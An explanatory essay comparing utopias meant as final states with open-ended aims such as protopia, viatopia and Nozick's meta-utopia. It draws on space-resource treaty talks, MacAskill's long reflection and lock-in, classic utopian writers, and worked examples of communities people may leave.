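# Aiming at Continued Improvement Instead of a Final State: Protopia, Viatopia and Self-Correcting Societies

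## What is the difference between aiming at a final state and aiming at continued improvement?

Most utopian writing since Plato's *Republic* has described a state of society that its author intends as final. Other writers on the long-term future decline to describe one. Some call for steady improvement with no last stage (protopia), some for a society well placed to steer itself toward something very good (viatopia), and some for rules under which many communities can try different ideals side by side (meta-utopia). This is an old dispute in political philosophy. Since the late 2010s it has drawn new interest from philosophers who think that people now alive may soon make choices, especially about artificial intelligence and the settlement of space, that later generations will find very hard to undo.

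### A treaty on resources in space

States are negotiating over one such choice at the United Nations. International law already forbids any country to claim sovereignty over part of the Moon or any other celestial body. It is less clear who owns the ice or metal that a company digs up there. SRI (2025), an organisation that sent comments to the negotiators, points out that the Moon Treaty bans appropriating natural resources only when they are "in place", and that several countries have passed laws that let their nationals own whatever they remove. SRI wants an international statement that extraction does not count as appropriation, to give companies and investors the certainty they need to commit money. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) stresses instead that only a few countries can currently extract anything in space, and that the use of these resources should benefit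 all humankind.

The talks have not yet produced an agreed text. In April 2026 the working group's chair told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* that delegates were working through a draft of recommended principles, starting with the preamble, and hoped for consensus by 2027. The version that Freeland and Ahmed (2025) circulated as the *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* puts disputed wording in square brackets, including a phrase about stewardship for present and future generations.

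Suppose that states go further and draft a binding treaty. One delegate wants a final settlement that sets out the fairest rule of ownership and is very hard to repeal. Investors could then plan, poorer countries could count on their share, and no state would have a reason to wait until it was stronger and then demand new terms. A second delegate wants to keep the rule open to revision, because nobody yet knows what the resources will be worth, who will be able to reach them or what people a century from now will consider fair. The two might agree on every fact, and even on which rule looks best today, but still disagree about how easily later governments should be able to change it.

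In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill takes the second delegate's side. He argues that a country or company could turn a temporary technical lead into permanent superiority, without fighting anyone, by seizing unclaimed resources in the solar system, where the Sun puts out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. He therefore suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, and writing new agreements so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless the parties renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. He also cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began under interim agreements, opened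 talks on definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat's members did, however, end with a definitive agreement. A person can want to keep a rule open to revision only until somebody finds the right one, or permanently. The difference matters for the most ambitious proposal of this sort, which would apply an interim arrangement to civilisation as a whole.

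### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed safe, stable period in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. MacAskill described it in the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The argument for it is that people today are probably making serious moral mistakes, and a civilisation that spread to the stars now would take those mistakes with it. Even a thinker as careful as Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of international cooperation, believed that women had no place in civil society and that some races ranked above others.

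Under MacAskill's remedy, humanity first reduces its risk of extinction to almost zero and gains far greater intelligence and knowledge of the world. Then it holds off on settling other stars, or building civilisation in any one way, and works on the question of what matters. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is one hundred-thousandth of the billion years our species may last. He also found the plan politically attractive because people with very different values could all support a period of inquiry, even when they could not agree on an ideal society.

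Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, built the idea into what he calls a grand strategy for humanity in his book *The Precipice*. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained its three phases: reach safety from existential catastrophe, work out the best use of humanity's potential, and then carry that out. He compared the first phase to putting out fires and installing alarms and sprinklers. He defended the order as means-ends reasoning, because people may be unable to revise what they decide to do with the universe and so should spend a long time deciding.

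Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether the second phase would look less like philosophy and more like tribal politics. Ord conceded that public debate today falls far below his standard of a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later. He also allowed that moral disagreement might be impossible to resolve, in which case the reflection should look for the best achievable compromise. MacAskill has since dropped the long timescale. In a note to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he writes that the reflection might take little calendar time if AI systems far more capable than people did much of the thinking.

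Neither philosopher says what the reflection would conclude, but the plan still points toward a final state. In the passage of *The Precipice* that introduces the term, which *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, humanity asks which of several visions would best realise its potential. Elsewhere in the book, Ord says the ultimate aim is a final answer to the question of what kind of future is best. He would let people act before the answer is complete, provided they are confident enough in its broad shape before each step that might prove irreversible. But the third phase is to put the answer into effect, so the plan includes an end state even though it doesn't describe one. Applied to the treaty, the plan would mean a long moratorium followed by a lasting allocation.

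One commenter on MacAskill's essay wanted to give up even an unspecified final state. The commenter proposed a society that never gives more than a provisional answer to the question of how to live, even after eons, for fear of settling on something that only seemed excellent to it. The commenter was unsure whether the idea was fully coherent.

### Four kinds of aim

The two aims differ in what people must specify in advance. Aiming at a final state requires a description of the finished society. People can compare their own society with that description, and once the two match, they only have to keep things as they are. A treaty with this aim would fix who owns what and protect that distribution.

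Following a direction requires much less than aiming at a final state, because people only need to be able to tell whether a proposed change would leave things better than they are now. They don't need to know where the series of changes leads. Negotiators following a direction would look for the worst fault in the present rules on space resources, fix it, watch what happened and then look for the next. Protopia is a direction in this sense. The futurist Kevin Kelly uses the name for a future of small, compounding improvements that also bring new problems.

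Someone who aims at a position aims at a definite condition of society, as with an end state, but values that condition for what people can reach from it. MacAskill compares this to lost travellers climbing a hill to see the country around them, though they do not want to live there. Viatopia, his name for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, is a position. Someone aiming at viatopia might leave most of space unclaimed until governments had become better at making such decisions together. The long reflection is also a position, and an end state is meant to follow it.

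The last kind of aim is a framework, a set of rules under which people pursue many ideals at once. Its supporters have to specify the rules but not the ideals. One example is meta-utopia, the philosopher Robert Nozick's scheme in which people form, join and leave communities with different ideals. In space, each group of settlers might choose its own system of property, under common rules that let members leave and stop any group from imposing its system on the rest.

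A proposal can fall under more than one of these headings. MacAskill suggests that Nozick's scheme could count as a viatopia, which would make the framework valuable because of where it leads. In MacAskill's own version of such a world, free choice among communities would allow the best societies to win out over time. Someone who values the variety of communities for its own sake could support the same rules while hoping that no society ever wins out.

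### Lock-in and the capacity for correction

Anyone pursuing any of the four aims has to reckon with lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, reproduced in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape while it is hot and which then sets, beautiful or deformed. The reviewer considers three of the claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity.

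Lock-in is hard to define precisely, as MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If it means a state that nobody can leave, the term excludes societies whose rulers could change them but never will, and MacAskill thinks those are among the central cases. If it means a state that very probably persists, the term excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. He prefers a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition has no sharp threshold, since it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is notable. It applies to good features as well as bad ones.

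On this definition, lock-in can happen long before anything looks rigid. If the treaty gave one country most of the solar system's energy, signing it would rule out most other futures, even though that country's government and laws might change many times afterwards. MacAskill also expects technology to make agreements more durable than any in the past. Two countries could build their military and police systems around artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) and have those systems enforce a treaty indefinitely.

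The capacity for correction is a society's ability to notice its mistakes, decide to change course and carry out the change. If any step fails, the mistake stays in place. Suppose the space treaty lapses every 20 years unless the parties renew it. The expiry date helps mainly by forcing them to make a decision. Somebody still has to find out who has gained and lost under the treaty. The parties then need a procedure that can reach a decision, which a unanimity rule might prevent. And if the largest owner has meanwhile outgrown everyone else, a decision to redistribute may have no effect.

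Repeated renewal also risks lock-in. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) describes a government that can entrench itself for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those to secure 40. MacAskill hopes that reflection can grow in the same way. His example is a one-month world convention that adopts a one-year constitution, covering space resources among other things, and then renegotiates it. Jacob Watts, a commenter, replied that a description of ever longer conventions could equally fit a world sliding into lock-in.

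A society can also keep every option open and still go wrong. Ord considers a civilisation that follows a bad path for millions of years although it could turn back at any time. Because no irreversible moment ever comes, he calls this a failure to achieve humanity's potential rather than an existential catastrophe. Such a society lacks the first or second part of the capacity for correction, because its members either do not see the mistake or never decide to fix it.

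### Past ideals and present guidance

The main reason to avoid aiming at a final state is that people have chosen badly in the past. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that many of the ideal societies philosophers and novelists have described since Plato now look dystopian. Each generation was confident in its ideal, but its descendants found the errors obvious. He expects the same of any utopia designed today, and he thinks the record is bad even without counting the atrocities people have committed in the name of such ideals.

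The main worry about the alternatives to a final state is that they may be too vague to guide action. MacAskill raises this worry about protopia. During a rapid transition to very powerful AI, people would face many huge problems at once. Solving the most urgent problem first would not settle whether to speed up the technology for the sake of medicine and wealth or slow it down for the sake of safety and wisdom. Viatopia raises a similar question. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might contain includes both material abundance and the preservation of a wide range of possible futures. A delegate using this list in negotiations on space resources could cite the first item as a reason to start mining soon and the second as a reason to wait.

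## When did utopias stop being finished states?

Two writers argued in the 1790s that human improvement has no last stage, but neither designed a society to keep that improvement going. The novelist H. G. Wells (1905) tried to in *A Modern Utopia*. He wrote that before Darwin, people who planned ideal societies imagined perfect and static ones, in which each happy generation gave way to another exactly like it. His own would be kinetic, a stage in a long ascent. Dating the change to Darwin is too neat, both because of the two earlier writers and because Wells's description of the older utopias fits Plato's ideal city well but Thomas More's only in part.

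### What keeps Plato's and More's societies still

Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, describes a city of rulers, soldiers and producers. Socrates, the main speaker, defines justice as each class doing its own work, and he calls meddling between the classes the worst harm to a city. The rulers are to tell everyone that a god mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into people's souls, and that the city will fall if someone of iron or bronze guards it. Socrates is strictest about education, forbidding innovation in music and physical training because he believes that new styles of music lead in time to new laws. He expects good schooling to produce better people in each generation, but the constitution stays as its founders left it, and the city must always contain some people who understand it as they did.

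The ban makes sense if the city is already as good as a city can be, since any change would then make it worse. In Plato's account of political decline, such a change begins when the rulers miscalculate the right season for having children. Unsuitable heirs take over, and the city passes from rule by soldiers to rule by the rich, then rule by the people, and finally tyranny. The city has no office for investigating whether its original design was the best one.

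More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island of 54 cities so alike that a traveller who knows one knows them all. Officials move people between households and cities to keep their sizes steady, and citizens need permission to travel. Anyone who deliberates on public affairs outside the senate or the popular assembly faces death. The law is meant to stop the prince and senior officials from plotting to enslave the people, but it would also stop ordinary citizens from organising for reform.

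Yet More's islanders are less complacent than Wells suggests. They eagerly learn Greek, papermaking and printing from foreign visitors. They ask God in their public prayers to show them any better form of government or religion. They accept that their society may be mistaken, although they are allowed to discuss possible mistakes only in the official assemblies.

Wells objected on practical grounds that both designs depended on keeping outsiders away. Plato's city stood ready for war, and More's Utopia was an island. Wells expected epidemics, foreign economic power and flying machines to get past any such barrier. He argued that a state strong enough to shut out the modern world would be strong enough to rule it, so he gave his own utopia a whole planet.

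### Improvement without a last stage

William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, called human beings perfectible in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He meant that they could keep improving without end, not that they could become perfect. He pointed out that the two ideas conflict: "If we could arrive at perfection, there would be an end to our improvement." He had revised the book twice by the end of 1797, and the first revision softened some of its more utopian statements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000).

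Godwin held that people act on their opinions about what is best, and that vice comes from mistaken opinions. He thought that sound reasoning, adequately communicated, always defeats error. Each person it convinces can convince others, and children grow up with fewer prejudices than their parents had to overcome. He believed this process can't finish, because the mind starts out knowing nothing and adds to its knowledge for as long as it perceives anything.

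Godwin counts a truth as "adequately" communicated only when the listener distinctly grasps it, so no failure to persuade can count against his claim. He admits that money and power sometimes make the worse argument pass for the better. He notes that critics of the doctrine of the Trinity had not clearly lost their debate, yet fifty years later hardly a trace of their work remained. A growing stock of impressions does not guarantee growing wisdom either, since people can also accumulate errors.

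Godwin blamed government for holding this process back, because a law turns one generation's opinion into a standing command. He therefore wanted government to fade away as understanding spread. He distrusted revolutions because fear and hatred keep people from reasoning clearly. He wanted change to be "moderate and as it were imperceptible, but continual", a phrase quoted in *Godwin*, Libertarianism.org's summary of a 1978 article on his philosophy.

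The French mathematician Condorcet went even further in *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind*, arguing that human perfectibility is indefinite and that progress can vary in speed but never reverse while the Earth keeps its present place and resources. He wrote the book after a revolutionary faction had outlawed him, and it came out in 1795, the year after his death. Keith Michael Baker, who translated the last chapter in 2004 as *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, usually replaces "perfectibility" with words such as "ameliorability" and "betterment". He explains that the modern English word suggests absolute perfection more strongly than the French word did in Condorcet's time.

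Condorcet thought science and teaching would keep improving each other. As facts accumulate, scholars find general laws and simpler methods, so a person of the same ability can learn more. A young man leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. Better teaching then produces more scientists. Condorcet guessed that even in the most enlightened countries, barely one talented person in fifty received the necessary instruction. More equal schooling would also make work and wealth more equal, which would make schooling more equal still. He expected morals to improve too, because he traced most bad conduct to bad laws or to people's mistakes about their own interests.

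Condorcet raised an objection that Thomas Malthus would make famous in 1798. If prosperity lets the population grow, it may eventually outgrow the food supply, and people may fall back into misery. He replied that this point was very distant, and that by the time people reached it they would understand that their duty to future children was to make them happy, not simply to have more of them.

Condorcet also distinguished two kinds of "indefinite" improvement, using the average length of life as his example because it can be measured. It might keep rising forever but never pass some ceiling, say 150 years, in which case the gains must eventually become tiny. Or it might in time pass any number that anyone can name. He admitted that nobody knew which case described human improvement in general.

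If there is a ceiling, endless improvement still has a destination, and fully describing the ceiling would mean describing an ideal state that people approach but never reach. In a chapter on the sixteenth century in the translation *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, Condorcet remarks that More followed Plato in offering a model that people should continually approach. On this reading, Condorcet differed from Plato and More mainly in declining to describe such a model.

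### Wells's society in motion

Darwin gave Wells a reason to doubt that any such model exists. If every living thing is unique and no species has a fixed form, there is no ideal citizen or city to copy. Wells accused Plato of turning his back on truth in favour of a "museum of specific ideals". He extended the point to thought. Condorcet had hoped for a universal language of exact signs that would make error almost impossible. Wells mocked such schemes for assuming that people have settled the foundations of logic for ever. His utopians share a single language that keeps changing.

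Darwin's theory explains how species change without implying that they improve; Wells added the idea of improvement himself. He thought that nature improves a species by killing its weaker members, and that people in a good society would refuse to continue that way. But he still wanted "the better sort of people" to have the fullest opportunity to become parents.

Wells also had a theory of why states stop improving. He divides people roughly by imagination. Poietic, or creative, people imagine things beyond what anyone yet knows or accepts. Kinetic people are capable and trustworthy but don't want to do anything new, so a kinetic utopia, despite its name, can't depend on them alone. Creative people found a state and give it its ideas. Once it is orderly, efficient administrators get ahead more easily than experimenters and gradually take over. The state runs well but can no longer adapt,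 until conditions change and a revolution or a defeat lets creative people back in. Wells wanted to keep both order and invention without these collapses.

His founders concluded that nobody can organise creative work, but a state can provide the conditions for it. Everyone gets an education that leaves some free time, and later a minimum wage for a set amount of work, so that they still have leisure as adults. Every municipal power station has laboratories attached. Leases require mines and most large industrial plants to support research. Inventors share royalties with the institutions that produced them, and universities compete to publish good poems, novels and works of speculation. Many grant committees, with very different memberships, look for people the universities have missed. The whole system supports more than a million people. The variety of funders is the best part of the design,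 because a new idea does not have to please any one judge.

### Rule by the samurai

But the samurai, an order of volunteers whom Wells compares to Plato's guardians, hold nearly all political power and so largely decide which ideas to adopt. They are the only voters and hold almost every post in government, law and medicine. Any healthy adult over 25 may join by meeting the educational requirements and following the Rule, a code that forbids alcohol, tobacco, betting, acting and most buying for resale. Members read aloud every day from the order's own anthology, buy and read at least one recent book a month and spend a week each year alone in the wilderness.

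Wells gave the order some ways to correct itself. A council revises the Rule every three years. Juries of samurai also decide every three years whether to keep each official, and they usually do. Between a tenth and half of the supreme legislature must come from outside the order, on the theory that people who have lived less strictly have a kind of wisdom that the disciplined lack.

The entrance examination works against all this. Wells's narrator objects that it will shut out people with great but irregular creative gifts. His guide, a utopian version of himself, agrees and says the order wants a certain ordinariness. Wells's utopia therefore deliberately gives power to capable, unoriginal people, though by his own theory a state decays when such people replace creative ones in power.

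Wells could answer that creative people need money, freedom and an audience more than they need votes. Some of them join the order anyway. The guide does creative work, studying criminals and prison officials because many utopians dislike the system of exiling criminals to islands. So the society is good at noticing mistakes and proposing remedies, the first part of the capacity for correction. But the samurai decide which remedies to adopt, and because only they vote, even the legislators from outside the order presumably owe their seats to them. Outsiders could therefore say that the order itself was a mistake, but they could not vote it out.

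The order also tends to reproduce itself. The narrator observes that its marriage rules make it partly hereditary, and children in many schools learn its anthology. Wells expected that the samurai might one day absorb almost everyone. That would end the exclusion, but most people would then have grown up with the same anthology.

### A revolution that becomes a habit

Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed* (1974), subtitled *An Ambiguous Utopia*, describes a society with no ruling order, government, laws or private property. Its people are anarchists who follow the teachings of a woman named Odo. Their ancestors left the planet Urras for its dry moon, Anarres, several generations before the story begins. The settlers meant their society to be a permanent revolution, which each person would renew by thinking and choosing freely.

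By the time of the story, custom restricts people in many of the ways law would. Shevek, a physicist, struggles to publish his theories because a senior colleague, Sabul, controls what gets printed and wants his own name on the work. Sabul has no legal authority to do this. Shevek's friend Tirin writes a satirical play, meets public disapproval and ends up in an asylum. Anyone may refuse a work posting, but most people accept theirs because they fear their neighbours' contempt. When Shevek and his friends set up a group to print what they like and communicate with Urras, many people treat them as traitors.

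The novel raises a difficulty for Godwin, who blamed government for freezing opinion. Le Guin imagines people who have abolished government but whose opinions freeze anyway, because they enforce them on one another and on themselves. A legislature can repeal a written law, but the customs of Anarres are unwritten, and most people there would deny that anyone is forcing them to do anything. A dissenter must therefore first persuade them that there is something to correct. But Odo's principles still allow anyone to start a new group, and Shevek challenges the habits of Anarres by taking that founding principle literally.

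A story like this can expose a gap in Godwin's reasoning and show how a free society might harden, but not how often this happens, because Le Guin decided what her characters would do. Anarres is also poor, prone to drought and nearly without contact with other worlds. Any of these conditions might explain its conformity better than anarchism does, and we can't test this by observing how the same society would develop with better harvests. Wells faces the same difficulty, since his guide only reports that the founders combined progress with stability and that the arrangement has lasted for centuries.

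### Who decides what counts as an ascent

Godwin left the judgement to each individual and trusted argument to bring people into agreement. Condorcet was sure enough of the direction to name the French and the Anglo-Americans as the peoples other nations would catch up with. He also expected European settlers in the Americas to civilise the "savage nations" there or cause them to disappear, even without conquest, and described this as part of humanity's advance. Wells gave people he classed as dull no part in directing the state, and expected them to drift towards and below the wage that qualified a person to marry. People in either group would have had good reason to deny that society was improving.

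Later philosophers looked for a standard that people could agree on more easily. Karl Popper asked reformers to start with the most urgent evils, while John Dewey treated growth as the measure. The people of Anarres, in Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, have no agreed standard. Shevek believes contact with Urras will revive their revolution, and his opponents believe contact will destroy it. The novel ends before Shevek lands back on Anarres.

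## Can a framework of many communities replace a single ideal?

People who can't agree on what counts as an improvement could each live among others who share their view. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) develops this idea in its third part. The earlier parts defend a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick admits that such a state is unlikely to inspire anyone to fight for it. He then tries to show, without relying on his theory of rights, that it is the best setting for utopia.

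### Worlds that people may leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you imagine the world you would most like to live in, including its inhabitants. The inhabitants have the same power, so each of them may stay or imagine a world they prefer and move there. Anyone in that new world may leave it in the same way. If you imagined a world with yourself as absolute monarch, your subjects would move to one containing all of them except you.

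Nozick calls a world stable if none of its members can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would last, given that everyone there would be equally free to leave. In *The framework for utopia*, Ralf Bader takes stability as Nozick's definition of utopia, the best imaginable world. Since people want different things, there will be many such worlds. A stable world can also change, because different institutions will satisfy its members once they want something else.

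Someone could cheat by imagining a world with slaves whose greatest wish is to be slaves in exactly that world. They would never leave, so the world would count as stable. Nozick therefore forbids people to imagine inhabitants who, as far as the imaginer knows, are bound to want to live there. He concedes that even with this rule, some stable worlds might be atrocious, because everyone in them could share an atrocious principle. He also doesn't prove that any stable world exists.

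### Three people and two communities

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe live in a commune that divides its income equally. Ana produces 12 units a week, and Ben and Chloe produce 6 each, so everyone receives 8. In a nearby town, people keep what they produce. If the three care only about income and can move for free, Ana will leave.

| Weekly income | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in the commune | 8 | 8 | 8 |
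| Ana in the town, the others in the commune | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The new arrangement is stable, unlike the commune of three. Ana can't do better than 12, and Ben and Chloe would get 6 in either place. They would much rather live in the old commune with Ana in it, but they know she would leave again. This is why Nozick counts only alternatives that people believe would last.

Now suppose that Ana also enjoys company, and each person she lives with is worth 3 units a week to her. The full commune gives her 8 in income and 6 in company, for a total of 14. She would get only 12 alone in the town, so she stays. Ben might suggest that he and Ana form a commune without Chloe and take 9 each, but Ana would refuse, because 9 in income and 3 in company come to only 12. Ben and Chloe won't leave Ana either, since their income would fall to 6. The commune's rules are the same as before, but it is now stable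 because Ana values company as well as income.

### Filtering instead of designing

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds, and the result is meta-utopia. Communities may turn applicants away, but a central authority, which Nozick identifies with his minimal state, stops them from invading one another and enforces each person's right to leave. Communities can be strict. A kibbutz may require all its members to share their income, and a religious village may restrict which books people read, although Nozick thinks a state would have no right to do either.

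His first argument for this arrangement is that people differ too much for any one community to suit them all. He asks the reader to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, the baseball player Yogi Berra and many others living in any utopia that someone has described in detail.

Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everyone, people still have to find out what it is. They could design it by working out a description and then building to that plan. Nozick compares this to cavemen sitting down to decide on the best possible society for all time. Or they could filter, by trying many communities and abandoning or changing the ones people dislike. Filtering requires less knowledge, because people can reject a bad community without being able to describe the best one.

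A filter can also improve with use. Founders can copy the communities that have done well, so later attempts start out better. People who have become used to better communities will reject some they would once have accepted. People can also revive a failed community when conditions have changed, whereas natural selection can't easily bring back a lost mutation.

A filter's results depend on which candidates go in and which ones it removes. As for what goes in, the framework permits experiments but doesn't require any, and Nozick accepts that people will be free to stagnate. Bader replies that people might then try too few new things, and that a larger state could in that case find good societies sooner by paying for experiments. He thinks only evidence can settle whether this would happen, so the argument from filtering can't show that the minimal state is always best.

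### Utopians who want everyone to join

Nozick expects most utopians to accept the framework, whatever their ideals. He divides utopians into three groups. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. Missionary utopians want everyone to join theirs, but only through persuasion. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force people into their pattern, and they will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

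Some critics object that Nozick can exclude the imperialists only by assuming the theory of rights he promised to do without. Bader defends him by distinguishing imperialistic communities from imperialistic conduct. A group with imperial ambitions may live by its own rules like any other, as long as it doesn't impose them on outsiders. This limit follows from the idea that utopia must be best for each person in it. People's wishes about their own communities can all be met together, unlike their wishes about how others should live, which conflict.

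This is a good answer to the charge of smuggling in rights, although it won't persuade an imperialist. Nozick's imperialist believes that a certain pattern of life is best even for people too corrupt ever to choose it, and concludes that someone must impose it forever. Such a person has no reason to care whether each member prefers the community they live in. The framework also imposes something on everyone, as Nozick admits, since people can choose their community but not the rules that govern relations between communities. He would let the societies within the framework change, and leave its details open to revision, but keep it permanently voluntary.

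### Archipelago and the morally exploratory world

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar scheme by considering a problem within liberalism. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he observes that people harm one another indirectly. A tobacco billboard leads more people to smoke, and an open box of doughnuts at work makes it harder to diet. If the state ignores such harms, real damage continues, but if it may ban them, every faction will find some indirect harm in what its opponents do, and people will go back to fighting over who controls everyone else.

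Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and dieters can all set up communities with the rules they want. A government called UniGov bans war between the islands, stops pollution that crosses borders and prevents communities from broadcasting media to others that don't want it. Anyone who wants to leave an island gets a free ticket. UniGov also regulates how parents raise children and taxes people who use one island's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. It does considerably more than Nozick's minimal state.

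MacAskill's version is the "morally exploratory world" of *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill compares it to John Stuart Mill's argument that free expression and individual liberty let the best ideas win out in competition. Free speech helps better ideas spread, and "fairly free migration" lets people leave unattractive societies. Charter cities, which have their own laws, could serve as experiments. The Crooked Timber review *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) complains that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. Those cities are weak support for a theory about free choice, particularly because a national government created them.

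MacAskill wants more from free choice than Nozick does. Nozick hopes that people will find communities that suit them, and he refuses to guess what those communities will be like after 150 years. MacAskill wants the best societies to win out, and he would even accept some lock-in for this purpose. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he argues that if some set of values is going to become fixed anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory ones.

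### The cost of leaving

Suppose again that Ana cares only about income, but that moving to the town would leave her worse off by the equivalent of 5 units a week in rent and lost friendships. She would have 7 left there, so she stays in the commune, where she gets 8. Nobody moves, and the commune looks stable even though Ana would rather live under the town's rules. Bader concludes that stability is a sign of utopia only if it would continue if moving were free and nobody were coerced. A state that helped people to move might therefore come closer to Nozick's own goal than the minimal state would.

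Nozick recognises that it is much harder to leave a community after half a lifetime than to decline to join it. He suggests that new members can insist on a contract that requires the community to compensate them if it later departs from an agreed structure, and they can use the money to move. This would help adults whom the community is eager to recruit, but it would do little for people who were born there or had nothing to bargain with.

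Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a choice between bad options is still voluntary if everyone else acted within their rights. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all rank the opposite sex in the same order. The most desired pair marry, then the next, until the last two must marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any other partner, but nobody has forced them to marry. If he is right, the commune does not wrong Ana by being hard to leave. But a filter works only when people leave the communities they dislike, so it fails whether injustice or the price of a house keeps them there.

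UniGov's free tickets would remove part of the cost of moving, but in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* Alexander doubts that many people would use them. He points out that Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons because property, jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. He suggests that the threat of exit could be enough to improve conditions, since factory owners who were losing workers to a rival community might allow a union. But he also notes that competition for residents has not made the states' policies converge. He ends by treating the archipelago as a pure case for comparison, not a practical plan. He has more hope for subcultures and online groups, which people can join without moving.

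The freedom to leave also doesn't help someone whom no other community will accept. In Nozick's model, an association refuses anyone who would take more from its members than they contribute, which could exclude a person with a serious illness. He qualifies this by noting that people often benefit from company without their neighbours losing anything, and that a community may adopt a rule of equal shares. Neither point guarantees anyone a place, whereas in Alexander's framework UniGov's capital has to admit everybody.

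### Children

Children don't choose the community they grow up in, and it influences what they will later want. Suppose the commune taught Ana from infancy to value each member's company at 3 units. The numbers would be the same as when she simply liked Ben and Chloe, and the commune would be just as stable.

Bader considers a version of this worry from the philosopher Peter Singer, who objected that Nozick ignores the circumstances in which people make their choices. Bader replies that the framework judges institutions by what people prefer, so it has no standard for criticising the preferences themselves. He accepts the uncomfortable result that a community could become utopian by brainwashing its discontented members.

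This is consistent, but it fits badly with Nozick's thought experiment. Nozick ruled out slaves designed to love slavery, because their contentment would have made the test trivial. A community that can shape its children as thoroughly as it likes comes close to having the same power to design contented members. Nozick says that somebody must make sure children learn about the alternatives, and he sees that a strict community may not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away, but he doesn't solve the problem.

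To protect children's freedom to leave, UniGov sends teachers to give every child in the archipelago a class about the other communities, including directions to the nearest official who can arrange an exit. This is probably the best remedy available, but it requires UniGov to decide what a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" contains. Parents who believe that doubt endangers their children's souls would not regard the class as neutral. A framework that protects children's freedom to leave therefore has to overrule some of the adults' ideals.

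### Harm to outsiders

Communities can also damage one another without invading. Nozick gives his central authority the task of settling their disputes and protecting people and their assets, which requires knowing who owns what. Bader observes that the argument about utopia contains no account of property. He adds that it doesn't forbid killing, since a community could become stable by killing everyone who wanted to leave. Nozick's theory of rights does rule out murder and theft, so Bader thinks the most charitable reading of the account of utopia is that it gives extra support to that theory, rather than being the independent argument Nozick wanted.

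For example, if two groups of settlers in space had different systems of property and both wanted to mine the same asteroid, the framework alone couldn't determine which group owned it.

Alexander's archipelago has a similar difficulty with indirect harm. UniGov can measure carbon emissions, but it must also decide when one island's culture is contaminating another's. People who disagreed about billboards in a single country may still disagree about broadcasts between islands. But the scheme should reduce the number of such disputes, because most of what annoys people happens near where they live, and their neighbours would mostly agree with them.

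### Does the best community attract the most people?

Nozick needs popular communities to be good only by their members' own standards. Bader offers three replies on his behalf to someone who thinks an objective standard exists. First, without the members' own standards, "utopia" becomes just a label for whatever a person's moral theory favours. Second, a society that is best for its members should also be one they recognise as best. Third, nobody knows enough to design the ideal society, so even a believer in objective standards has reason to let people experiment.

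MacAskill needs the third reply, which works only if people tend to move towards what is better. In the first version of the example, they might not. Suppose that, before any of the three knew how productive they would be, each had an equal chance of being the one who produces 12. The town would offer them 8 on average, but with a two-in-three chance of getting only 6. The commune would offer 8 for certain, so cautious people would all choose it as insurance against bad luck. But once Ana learns that she is the productive one, she leaves, and the commune can no longer insure the other two. The town gains a resident even though all three thought the commune was better when they judged impartially, before knowing how productive they would be. UniGov's tax on people who leave after using an island's schools is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

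People also judge a community mostly by how it treats them. They can tell whether the streets are safe and whether they have friends, but harm to foreigners or debts left to people not yet born give them less reason to leave. Simon, a commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay on viatopia, proposed keeping many types of civilisation and creating selection mechanisms that favour those with higher welfare. That is the right condition, but free movement alone doesn't satisfy it, because a community can grow through large families or an oil discovery as well as by making its members happy.

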